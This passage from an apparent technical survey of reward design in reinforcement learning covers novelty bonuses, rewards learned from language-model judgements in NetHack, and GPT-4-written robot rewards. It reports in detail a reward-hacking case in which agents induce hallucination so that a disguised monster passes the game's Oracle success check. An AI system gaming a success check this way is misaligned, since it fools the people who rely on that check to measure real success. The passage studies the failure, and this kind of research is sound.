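2. The program computes the bonus for every new screen and rescales it to keep its typical size steady.
3. PPO updates the policy using both rewards, with twice as much weight on the task reward.
4. The predictor trains on about a quarter of the new screens, which lowers the bonus for similar screens in future.

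In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible screen, and the bonus would disappear even in unexplored rooms. To check for this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, with many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit there were in the training set, the smaller the predictor's error on new ones, so the error did measure familiarity.

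RND also treats the task reward and the exploration bonus differently when a game ends. The task return stops at "game over", but the bonus return includes bonuses from later games. Otherwise, losing would forfeit those bonuses, giving the agent a strong reason to avoid a risky jump towards a new room. The task return stops because the agent could otherwise collect an early reward, lose on purpose and start again to repeat it. RND therefore trains a separate value estimate for each reward.

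### The noisy-TV problem

Many earlier bonuses rewarded an agent for failing to predict what would happen next. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because it can never predict the next image and so keeps earning the bonus. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

RND's predictor has an easier task because it receives the new screen itself and only has to reproduce the target network's output for it. That output is always the same for a given screen, so the predictor can eventually learn it.

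Burda and colleagues compared RND with a bonus for failing to predict the next screen's features, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Their version of Atari ignores the agent's chosen action 25% of the time and repeats its previous one. An agent at the edge of a room therefore can't tell whether its next move will take it into the next room. Agents with the next-screen bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, collecting bonus from this uncertainty.

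RND can still be distracted when random changes keep producing unfamiliar screens. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small grid world with the task reward at the top and dots along a corridor at the bottom. The dots moved to new random positions at the start of every episode, so they kept generating bonuses. Agents with RND did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone.

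### What RND achieved

Burda and colleagues trained most agents for 1.97 billion frames, or about 490 million environment steps. These were the average final scores on six games with sparse rewards:

| Game | PPO | Next-screen bonus | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
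| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND agents could make progress on Montezuma's Revenge even when they trained on the bonus alone. With the best settings, four of five runs reached a best score of 6,700. In this game, picking up keys and opening doors earns points and also leads to new rooms, so looking for novelty raised the score. On Pitfall!, agents with the same bonus earned no positive reward.

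With both rewards, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms but only occasionally finished the level. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. The final room is behind two locked doors, so the agent has to save two keys instead of using them for immediate points. The bonus for reaching the final room was too small and too distant for the agent to learn this.

Go-Explore, a later method, returns to places it has already reached and explores from there. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that it substantially exceeded the human world record of 1.2 million points on Montezuma's Revenge.

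### The same bonuses on 60 games

Novelty bonuses became popular largely because of Montezuma's Revenge. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether these bonuses also help on other Atari games. They added each of four bonuses to Rainbow, a learning algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN. Two were pseudo-counts, which use a model of past screens to estimate how often the agent has seen something similar. The others were RND and ICM. ICM rewards errors in predicting the next screen's features.

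The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but sometimes acts at random. Taïga and colleagues also tested noisy networks, which give no bonus and explore by adding random noise to the agent's network. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and trained every agent for 200 million frames. The table shows average scores on the seven games that researchers usually class as hardest to explore.

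| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts (CTS model) | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,435 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,646 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 4,340 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 3,025 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −1.8 | −6.5 | −15.7 |

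Only Montezuma's Revenge shows a large gain from either bonus. Across all 60 games, RND scored higher than ε-greedy on 25, lower on 34 and the same on one. Some losses were severe, such as the drop in average score on Chopper Command from 12,578 to 2,675. Noisy networks scored higher than ε-greedy on 44 games.

Tuning the bonuses on a single game could have caused this, so Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and one type of pseudo-count on five easier games. Scores improved on those five but not on easy games in general. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

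The results also show that the value of a bonus depends heavily on the learning algorithm. In Burda and colleagues' experiments on Venture, PPO scored nothing without a bonus and 1,859 with RND. Rainbow scored 1,592 without a bonus, exploring only through occasional random actions. On Private Eye, Rainbow without a bonus scored three times as much as PPO with RND, after about a tenth as many frames. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's replay buffer may explain this. The buffer lets the agent learn repeatedly from a rare success, so the agent has less need of a bonus to repeat it.

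But in an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that they used only RND's bonus formula and left out other techniques that had been critical to the method's performance. The study is strong evidence against adding a bonus to a good learner by default, but weaker evidence about what RND can do with its own learner and ten times as much training.

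### Turning the bonus down

Chen and colleagues responded with EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), which adjusts the balance between task reward and bonus during training. It looks for the policy with the highest total return among those that are already best for the task:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\text{total}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

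The best possible task return is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as a substitute. The main policy $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ learns from $(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{bonus}}$. From time to time, EIPO compares the two policies and updates $\alpha$ with a small step size $\beta$:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\,\big[J_{\text{task}}(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - J_{\text{task}}(\pi_{\text{task}})\big]$$

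If the main policy earns less task reward than the other one, the bonus is probably drawing it away from the task. The bracket is negative, so $\alpha$ rises and the task reward counts for more. If the main policy earns more, $\alpha$ falls and the bonus counts for more. If neither policy has found any task reward, the difference is zero and the bonus keeps its current weight.

The two policies take turns playing, and each learns from the other's games, so EIPO does not need twice as many environment steps. Reusing games this way assumes the policies stay similar. The constraint is only approximate, because the second policy may be far from optimal.

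Chen and colleagues trained agents on 61 Atari games with PPO as the learner, using at least five runs per game. A run with EIPO had a 65% chance of beating a run with plain PPO on the same game, averaged over all games. For RND the figure was 49%, which confirms the finding of Taïga and colleagues with a different learner. Some of the average scores show where the gain came from:

| Game | PPO | RND | RND with rescaled task reward | EIPO |
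|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,146 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 50,799 |

On James Bond, rescaling the task reward to a steady size removed the harm that RND caused. EIPO includes the same rescaling, so its advantage over ordinary RND does not come entirely from the constraint. But EIPO beat the rescaled version in most comparisons across the 61 games, and on Star Gunner it scored three times as much.

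It's less clear whether EIPO improves on RND where exploration is hard. On the 30 games where RND had beaten PPO, EIPO's mean score as a multiple of PPO's was slightly higher than RND's, but its median was lower, at 1.13 against 1.22. The mean is unreliable here because PPO averaged only 0.2 on Montezuma's Revenge, and dividing by such a small score lets that game outweigh the other 29.

EIPO had a 59% chance of beating a version of RND whose bonus shrank steadily on a fixed schedule during training. In most games EIPO reduced the bonus over time, but in some it raised the bonus again towards the end. When ICM replaced RND, EIPO's gains were less consistent, possibly because Chen and colleagues had not tuned the starting value and step size of $\alpha$ for that bonus.

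In 2023, Yuan, Li and colleagues introduced AIRS (Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping), which chooses from a fixed set of bonuses during training according to the task return each seems to produce. The designer therefore doesn't have to pick one bonus in advance. But until the agent earns some task reward, every bonus has the same estimated return, so AIRS has no basis for choosing between them.

### Learning from a few successes

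Once an agent has succeeded a few times, an algorithm can try to learn what those episodes had in common. Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, do this with SORS. The program stores the agent's episodes and ranks them by their sparse task return. It then trains a reward network to reproduce the ranking. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is the sum of the network's rewards over episode $\tau$, the usual model for such rankings is

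$$P(\tau_2 \text{ ranks above } \tau_1) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_2)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_1)} + e^{\hat R(\tau_2)}}$$

If the network's rewards sum to 1 over one episode and 3 over another, the model gives a probability of 0.88 that the second episode ranks higher. Training raises this probability if the second episode earned more task reward. Because the network has to divide each sum among individual steps, it can turn one reward at the end of an episode into many smaller, earlier ones. The policy trains on these rewards instead of the task reward.

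SORS makes better use of a rare success than LIRPG does. LIRPG uses each episode for one update, whereas SORS stores episodes and can compare a success with every failure. One success among 1,000 episodes gives 999 useful pairs. But with so few successes, the network may also reward details unrelated to success. If every episode has failed, every pair is a tie, so none of them is useful.

Memarian and colleagues proved that two rewards have the same best policies if they rank all possible trajectories in the same order and the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, the same ranking can lead to different best policies. Suppose one action always leads to a return of 1, while another leads to 0 or 3 with equal probability. The gamble is better, with an average of 1.5. A learned reward could keep the same order but replace the returns of 0, 1 and 3 with 0, 1 and 1.1. The gamble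 would then average 0.55, and the safe action would look better.

In practice, the learned reward reproduces the ranking only approximately and only for episodes the agent has seen, so the theorem supports the method but does not guarantee its result. On several simulated MuJoCo robots with sparse rewards, SORS learned significantly faster than SAC trained directly on the task reward. In some cases it learned about as fast as SAC with a hand-designed dense reward.

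### Adding a bonus to a learned reward

Devidze and colleagues combine a learned reward with a novelty bonus in ExploRS. The agent trains on

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + r_\phi(s,a) + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{N(s')}}$$

where $r_\phi$ is the learned reward and $N(s')$ is roughly the number of visits to states like the new one. Before the first success, the bonus gives the agent a reason to explore. It falls to a tenth of its value when $N$ grows a hundredfold.

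Like LIRPG, ExploRS trains $r_\phi$ to raise the task return, but it uses a simpler update. For each action in a stored episode, it changes $\phi$ in proportion to

$$\pi(a \mid s)\,\big(G^{\text{task}} - V^{\text{task}}(s)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\Big[r_\phi(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, r_\phi(s,b)\Big]$$

If the task return after an action was higher than the critic predicted, the update raises the learned reward for that action relative to other actions in the same state. If all returns and predictions are zero, $\phi$ does not change and only the bonus guides the agent. Unlike LIRPG, ExploRS also works with agents that don't use policy gradients, because its formula doesn't need the gradient of the policy.

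Devidze and colleagues argue that the learned reward and the bonus each make up for a weakness of the other. Without the bonus, the agent may never reach a first success from which to learn the reward. A bonus on its own can keep drawing the agent to distracting parts of the environment even after it has found the task reward. They also criticize SORS for learning the order of returns but not how far apart they are, which can be a problem if small, distracting rewards occur alongside a much larger one.

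The ExploRS paper supports the combination with a theoretical analysis of a chain of states with distracting regions and a very sparse reward, and with experiments in several environments with sparse or noisy rewards. The argument for ExploRS is strongest before the agent first succeeds. Afterwards, its learned reward has the same short horizon as LIRPG's, because the formula above credits each action only with its immediate learned reward.

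### Training on several intrinsic rewards in 2026

Cho and Tran's method, IRPO, trains a separate exploratory policy on each intrinsic reward instead of adding a bonus to the task reward. The exploratory policies that earn more task reward have more influence on the starting policy they share. After training, the agent uses the best exploratory policy.

The intrinsic rewards come from a learned map of how the environment's states connect, and they encourage the agent to travel to distant regions. Over ten runs each on eight maze tasks and one task in which a robot arm had to reach a point, IRPO had the best final performance on seven tasks and roughly tied with other methods on the other two. The step counts included the data used to learn the map.

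DRND, a newer version of RND, barely improved on PPO in the grid mazes and failed completely on the robot arm. Cho and Tran attribute this to the difficulty of learning from the sum of a task reward and a changing bonus. IRPO keeps the two rewards separate, which may explain its better results, but it also used a different bonus. When a random network supplied its intrinsic rewards instead, IRPO did about as well in one maze, though with more variation, and worse in another.

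IRPO needs a lot of data. With six intrinsic rewards and five exploratory updates, it collects 36 batches of experience to update the starting policy once. Plain PPO learned with fewer steps on several tasks, although it often ended with a lower score. IRPO also needs at least one exploratory policy to find some task reward. Cho and Tran tested it mainly on navigation tasks, where travelling far is a good way to find the goal, and did not test it on Atari games.

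### Knowledge, steps, variation and failures

Novelty bonuses require little knowledge of a particular game, but people still choose the type of bonus and its weight. ExploRS also needs a rule for deciding which states count as the same, and IRPO needs a set of intrinsic rewards that lead the agent to useful states.

RND used about 490 million steps per run, compared with 50 million in the tests with Rainbow. EIPO used 49 million on most games and 98 million on Montezuma's Revenge. Tuning can take far more steps. Taïga and colleagues list nine bonus weights and six learning rates for RND, and five runs of every combination would take 13.5 billion steps on Montezuma's Revenge alone.

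Results on Montezuma's Revenge vary widely, partly because one early choice, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or right, can affect the whole run. When Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with ten new seeds, the results differed greatly from those of the original five runs, although small changes in the code may also have contributed.

Agents with an exploration bonus can fail by pursuing novelty after it stops being useful. Once RND agents had collected the points they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Learned rewards fail less visibly when successes are missing, because the reward network stops improving.

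## Learning a reward from a language model's judgements in NetHack

A novelty bonus can guide an agent before it earns any task reward, but it rewards useless discoveries as much as useful ones. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the game. Language models learn much of this knowledge from human-written text, and researchers have turned the models' judgements into intrinsic rewards. They developed two of these methods, Motif and ONI, on NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987.

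### Why NetHack rewards need expert knowledge

In NetHack, the player guides a hero down through more than 50 dungeon levels to fetch an amulet and then escape with it. The levels are new in each game, and if the hero dies, the player has to start again from the beginning. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) made the game available for training agents. They count over 450 items and 580 types of monster, which interact in ways that are hard to guess. For example, greasing the hero's armour stops a kraken from grabbing the hero, but a cursed can of grease makes the hero drop weapons and rings.

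Agents usually train on the game score, which rises when the hero kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper into the dungeon. The score is only a rough guide to good play. Expert players can win while keeping their score low, and *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) points out that an agent could raise its score forever without leaving the first level.

In a 2021 competition, programs with hand-written rules easily beat trained agents. The best program's median score was nearly three times that of the best entry with a neural network. One of its rules was to pray when the hero was fainting from hunger, but at most once every 500 turns. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that it was unclear how best to give a reinforcement learning agent this kind of knowledge.

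A hand-designed reward can easily go wrong. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, added the hero's change in health to the score reward and trained an ordinary agent for 30 billion steps. It did no better than one trained on the score alone, probably because the new term discouraged fighting and exploring. A reward written for one goal is also of little use for another. An agent that should collect gold and avoid fights needs different terms from one that should hunt monsters.

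### Motif fits a reward to preferences

NetHack displays a short message on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, built a reward from these messages in four steps:

1. They trained agents on the game score, saved what the agents saw, and drew 500,000 pairs of observations.
2. For each pair, the language model Llama 2 summarised its knowledge of NetHack, analysed the two messages and chose the one that suggested more progress, or neither.
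3. A small network learned to assign each message $m$ a number $r_\phi(m)$ that reproduces these choices.
4. New agents trained on this reward, either alone or together with the task reward.

The third step applies the ranking formula from SORS, described in the previous section, to single messages instead of whole episodes. Training minimises $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the formula gives to the language model's choice. If the language model chose neither message, the loss is the average of the losses for the two choices. Suppose the network gives "You kill the newt!" a 2 and "It's solid stone." a 0. The formula then gives a probability of 0.88 that the first message is better. The loss is 0.13 if the language model chose the first message, 2.13 if it chose the second, and 1.13 if it chose neither. When it chose neither, training moves the two numbers closer together.

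Before giving these numbers to an agent, Klissarov and colleagues rescaled them, set those below the median to zero, and divided the rest by a power of the message count:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(m)/N(m)^3 & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \geq \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the median and $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. A message that gives a reward of 1 the first time gives 0.125 the second time and 0.037 the third. Its total reward per episode can't exceed about 1.2, however often it appears.

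This division is essential because the language model rewards events such as opening a door, which achieve nothing by themselves but often lead to something good. Klissarov and colleagues therefore compare their reward to a value function, which is also the ideal potential for shaping. Shaping would reward changes in this value, but Motif rewards the value itself, so an agent could keep collecting reward by repeating one promising event. Many experts made the mistake of rewarding value directly on the Hungry-Thirsty task. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division, their agents got stuck in endless loops, pursuing objects that their limited set of actions did not let them use.

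### Motif against the score and novelty bonuses

Agents trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than agents trained only on the score, and agents trained on both scored higher still. The score-trained agents rushed down into levels they were too weak to survive. They also killed their own pet in 99.4% of games, because this earns points. Agents trained only on Motif's reward did so in 33.4% of games, though this rate varied widely.

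Klissarov and colleagues also tested three novelty bonuses, RND, NovelD and E3B. None significantly improved on the task reward alone when the task was to raise the score, and none made meaningful progress on the Oracle task, which requires finding a character several levels down. But RND ended up ahead of Motif on the easy task of reaching the second level, and some bonuses helped agents reach the fourth. Küttler and colleagues had predicted that novelty would probably not be enough in NetHack, where almost every situation is new.

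Motif's main drawback is the data it needs before training can start. Ten agents with different random seeds each trained for a billion steps to supply the messages. They also needed the dense score reward, even when the final task's reward was sparse. But the quality of their play mattered little. Motif worked almost as well after Klissarov and colleagues discarded every pair that included an observation from a game with a score above 700.

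### ONI labels messages while the agent plays

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, removed the need for this data. Their system, ONI, learns the reward and the policy at the same time. (Its first author is Qinqing Zheng, not the Zheng who developed LIRPG.)

Language models are too slow to label every step. ONI runs 480 copies of the game and collects about 30,000 steps per second. Its language model, a version of LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, labelled about 810,000 messages in a run of 19 to 20 hours, or roughly 12 per second. At that rate, labelling each of the run's 2 billion steps would take more than five years.

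ONI therefore never makes the agent wait for a label. The work is split into processes that run side by side:

- The agent plays, and the program puts new messages in a queue.
- The language model, on a separate machine, labels the newest messages first.
- Another process stores the labels, and in two of ONI's three versions a reward network trains on them.
- The policy trains on whatever reward the latest labels or network provide.

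This arrangement keeps 80% to 95% of the original training speed. The language model labels at most about 0.04% of observations, but those labels cover a larger share because most screens have no message and common messages recur often.

### Three ways to turn labels into a reward

The simplest version, retrieval, asks the language model whether a message is helpful (1) or not (0) and stores the answer in a table $\mathcal{H}$:

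$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{H}(m) & \text{if } m \text{ is in the table} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The classification version trains a network on the same labels to estimate the probability $p_\phi(m)$ that a message is helpful. The reward is 1 if this exceeds a threshold $\eta$, which Zheng and colleagues set to 0.5:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}\big[p_\phi(m) > \eta\big]$$

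The ranking version asks for comparisons between two messages, as Motif does. Since the data keeps changing, it rescales the network's output with a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and keeps only values above the mean:

$$z = \frac{r_\phi - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad r_{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Version | Reward for an unlabelled message | Larger reward for a larger success? |
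|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Always 0 | No |
| Classification | Predicted from similar messages | No |
| Ranking | Predicted from similar messages | Yes |

All three versions divide the reward by $N(m)^3$, multiply it by a weight and add it to the task reward. On the sparse tasks, the classification version gives 0.4 the first time a helpful message appears and 0.05 the second time. Finding the Oracle gives 500 after scaling, as much as the first appearances of 1,250 different helpful messages.

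Unlike LIRPG's reward, the rewards in Motif and ONI depend only on the language model's labels, so they can guide an agent that has never succeeded at the task. But if these rewards lead the agent to do worse at the task, the lower task return doesn't correct them.

### ONI against Motif

Zheng and colleagues trained every agent for 2 billion steps, with five seeds per method. Of the four tasks, only raising the score has a dense reward. Finding the Oracle, reaching the staircase on the third level and reaching the staircase on the fourth level all have sparse rewards. Agents trained on the task reward alone did reasonably well on the score but failed completely on the other three tasks.

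ONI's classification version matched Motif on the score and both staircase tasks and did worse only on the Oracle task. It didn't need the extra billion steps that Zheng and colleagues attribute to Motif's data collection, and it didn't use the score as a reward on the sparse tasks. When agents trained with no task reward, it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress.

Retrieval did slightly worse than classification. Ranking did no better than classification, even though it can tell a few gold pieces from a rare treasure. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this ability matters little early in the game, where agents see only a small share of all possible messages. By contrast, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* that rewards based on comparisons far outperformed numerical scores from a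 language model on NetHack. The results may differ because a language model can answer a yes-or-no question more consistently than it can give a number.

ONI needed even fewer labels than it collected. Running the language model on four graphics cards instead of one produced many more labels but did not significantly change performance. Zheng and colleagues then randomly discarded most of the labels. With only 1% left, which would be about 8,000 at the usual labelling rate, retrieval did much worse, while classification did about as well as before. A classification network that has learned that killing a newt is helpful can apply this to a jackal, but the table used for retrieval needs a separate label for each.

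The ranking version was more fragile. It failed to learn when the program removed repeated messages before choosing pairs. The blank message, which agents receive most often, then became one of about 70,000, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that it appeared in too few training pairs for the network to learn its value.

Henaff and colleagues found that Motif's reward still improved on the score reward alone in much longer runs of 30 billion steps. They got the best results by combining it with an agent that switches between several policies, each with its own reward.

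### A word-matching reward does almost as well

An earlier method, ELLM, uses a language model to suggest goals instead of judging events. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, gave the model a description of the current situation at every step and asked what to do next. A second language model turned each suggested goal $g_i$ and a caption $c$ of what the agent had just done into vectors, and the agent earned a reward if the two were similar enough:

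$$r_{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} \max_i \cos(c, g_i) & \text{if this exceeds a threshold } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program dropped goals the agent had already achieved in that episode. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, about 65% of the suggested goals were sensible and achievable. Most of the others made no sense or didn't fit the situation, such as chopping a tree when none was in view.

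ELLM needs a language model at every step, so Zheng and colleagues could not run it on NetHack. They built a substitute, ELLM-BoW (for "bag of words"), which adds up ready-made vectors for the words in a message and compares the sum with the sum for one fixed goal sentence. It also divides the result by $N(m)^3$, and without this division it never succeeded on any of the three sparse tasks.

With the division, this crude method closely tracked or matched Motif and ONI on the four tasks. A reward for messages that sound like killing monsters, collecting gold or taking stairs worked nearly as well, so it is hard to credit Motif's and ONI's results on these tasks to a deep understanding of NetHack. The words still mattered, since agents made no meaningful progress on the Oracle task when Klissarov and colleagues gave every message the same value.

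### Opposite goals

Matching words and judging meaning can give different results when a goal includes something to avoid. "Collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold" contain the same words, so their word vectors have the same sum. Zheng and colleagues trained agents on longer versions of these two goals, without any task reward. The two agents behaved almost identically with ELLM-BoW, but with ONI's retrieval version one concentrated on gold and the other on fighting.

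The comparison favours ONI somewhat, because its prompt contained four example messages with the correct label for each goal. For the fighting goal, for instance, the prompt stated that picking up five gold pieces was unhelpful. Motif's prompt had no such examples, but changing its goal still changed the agents' behaviour. Compared with a prompt that gave no goal, agents collected 106% more gold when the prompt favoured gold, killed 150% more monsters when it favoured combat, and descended 17% more when it favoured descent. Changing a sentence is much less work than designing a new reward, although the language model still has to label the messages again and a new agent has to be trained.

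### Hallucinating the Oracle

Agents trained with both Motif's reward and the task reward succeeded on the Oracle task in about 30% of games. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues watched the agents play and found that the agents almost never left the first level.

The agents had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat its corpse, which makes the hero hallucinate. Other monsters then take on random appearances. The agents stayed close to one of these monsters without attacking until it looked like the Oracle. The program that checks for success uses only the monster's appearance, so it counted the task as complete.

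The fault was in the task reward, so even a potential-based shaping reward would not have removed it. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick. Motif's reward made agents better at surviving and fighting, which gave them access to it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts the success rate at 40% and concludes that no environment should be assumed free of such loopholes just because weaker methods have not found any.

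Small changes to the prompt determined whether the agent cheated. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded it without changing its meaning much, agents went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle, but the game score did not change significantly. In another test, which counted only successes without hallucination, Motif still succeeded, though less often.

Zheng and colleagues knew about the trick but kept the original check, so ONI's success rate on this task doesn't show how many agents found the real Oracle. ONI did worse than Motif only on this task, perhaps partly because Motif's agents used the trick more often.

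### Is this autonomous learning?

Nobody labels messages or adjusts a formula once ONI is running, but much of what its reward encodes came from people. Players have documented NetHack for decades, and language models trained on that text can describe the game's goal and dangers. A model without this background would judge messages poorly. For example, when Klissarov and colleagues asked FLAN-T5 XXL, an older language model, about NetHack, it wrongly described the game as a first-person shooter.

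ONI's standard prompt also gives the model hints. It asks for agents that maximise the score and mentions killing monsters, collecting gold and taking the stairs. Three of its four examples show the model which messages to call helpful. On the sparse tasks, ONI doesn't need the numerical score, but the people who wrote its prompt described the score in words. Such hints are useful but not essential, since Motif did well on the score task without any in its prompt, and adding one sentence of hints improved its performance significantly.

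Finally, both methods depend on text that NetHack's developers wrote to inform players. Most robots and many games provide no such messages. A model that describes or judges images could replace the text, but only if it interprets the images correctly. In the 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues used an image model to reward a simulated robot arm for sweeping an object into a hole, and agents succeeded only 15% of the time. Training the image model on about 100 captioned pictures of the task raised the success rate considerably.

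ONI is therefore better described as an automatic way to transfer human knowledge than as an agent that learns for itself what is worth doing. RND is more autonomous in this sense, but it achieved much less on NetHack.

Using the language model as the player would make a separate reward unnecessary. Klissarov and colleagues tried this in 2023 without success, and GPT-4o also played poorly in the 2024 comparison. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) describes training language models to play NetHack with the change in game score as the reward, which makes the score the measure of good play again, despite its faults.

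### Knowledge, steps, variation and failures

People supplied the prompt, the goal, the game's messages and, for ONI, four labelled examples. The language model had also learned about NetHack from people's writing.

ONI and Motif each used 2 billion steps per run in that comparison. Motif also needed at least a billion steps to collect its data, though several agents can share that data. Zheng and colleagues used further runs to test different reward weights and thresholds. Step counts don't include the language model's computation, such as labelling 810,000 messages in a single ONI run.

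Klissarov and colleagues (2023) used ten seeds for their main results, and Zheng and colleagues used five. Differences between seeds account for only part of the variation in results, since rewording the prompt also changed how agents solved the Oracle task.

The worst failure, the hallucinated Oracle, looked like a breakthrough when judged by success rate alone. Klissarov and colleagues discovered it only by examining how the agents behaved. Other failures, such as agents stuck in loops or a word-matching reward that ignored the word "not", were easier to spot.

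## Reward code by people and by language models for simulated robots

The code for a simulated robot has variables for its joint angles, speeds and distances, and engineers write its reward as a few more lines of that code. Since 2023, researchers have also had language models write these lines. The model drafts several rewards, researchers train a simulated robot on each, and the model revises the best one, much as human designers do.

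### An expert's reward, term by term

Isaac Gym is a simulator that runs many copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor. Its developers wrote a reward for each of its tasks. The reward for Ant, a four-legged robot, and for Humanoid has the same form, because both robots have to run as fast as possible. The program adds up these terms at every step:

| Term | What the robot gains or loses |
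|---|---|
| Progress | Distance gained towards a target, divided by the length of the step |
| Alive | A constant while the torso is above a set height |
| Upright | A bonus while the torso is within about 22 degrees of vertical |
| Heading | A full bonus for facing the target, and less as the robot turns away |
| Actions | A penalty for large motor commands |
| Effort | A penalty for the power the motors use |
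| Joint limits | A penalty for joints at the end of their range |
| Death | A penalty when the torso drops below the set height |

Only the progress term matches the task score, which is the distance gained. If a step lasts 1/60 of a second and the robot gets 5 centimetres closer, the term equals 3, the robot's speed in metres per second. Moving away subtracts as much reward as moving the same distance closer adds, so this robot can't accumulate reward by going in circles as the 1998 bicycle did.

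The bonuses for being alive, upright and facing the target do not cancel in this way. A robot that stands still facing the target collects all three at every step, so the designer has to keep them small enough that running earns more reward. The manufacturer's reward for the Unitree G1 is a similar weighted sum.

### How Eureka writes and revises rewards

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write such rewards from scratch. Their system repeats four steps:

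1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that computes the robot's observations, but not the expert reward. It writes 16 rewards in Python.
2. PPO trains one policy on each reward that runs without errors.
3. The program scores each policy on the task itself, for example by how far the robot ran, and keeps the best reward.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward and a record of how each term and the task score changed during training. It then writes 16 revised versions.

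A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, which adds up to as many as 400 training runs.

One task requires a simulated hand to turn an object to a series of target orientations. GPT-4's reward had a single term for getting close to the target. In the record, this term levelled off at around 0.34 while the hand reached up to 9.29 targets in a row. GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning the object faster than 5 radians per second, and that number rose to 10.43.

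But the new term, meant to discourage spinning too fast, barely penalizes the fastest spins. For a spin speed $\omega$ above 5, the penalty is $e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$, which is almost 1 just above the limit, 0.007 at 5.5 and practically zero at 6. The higher score may be due to chance, because the search trains only one policy per reward. Selecting rewards by task score can find one that works without anyone understanding why, but it can also keep one that contains a mistake.

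When GPT-4 saw only the task score, without the record of individual reward terms, results on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6% on average. Two rounds of 16 rewards each also did better than a single round of 32.

### Eureka against the expert rewards

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with expert rewards on 29 tasks, nine from Isaac Gym and 20 that require two robot hands. They report that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% is 24 tasks and appears to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the others.

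For the Isaac Gym tasks, they measured improvement with a normalised score:

$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{task reward alone}}{|\text{expert} - \text{task reward alone}|}$$

A score of 1 means that Eureka's reward did as well as the expert's. One reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98, so the Eureka paper limits each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, which keeps a few tasks from dominating the result.

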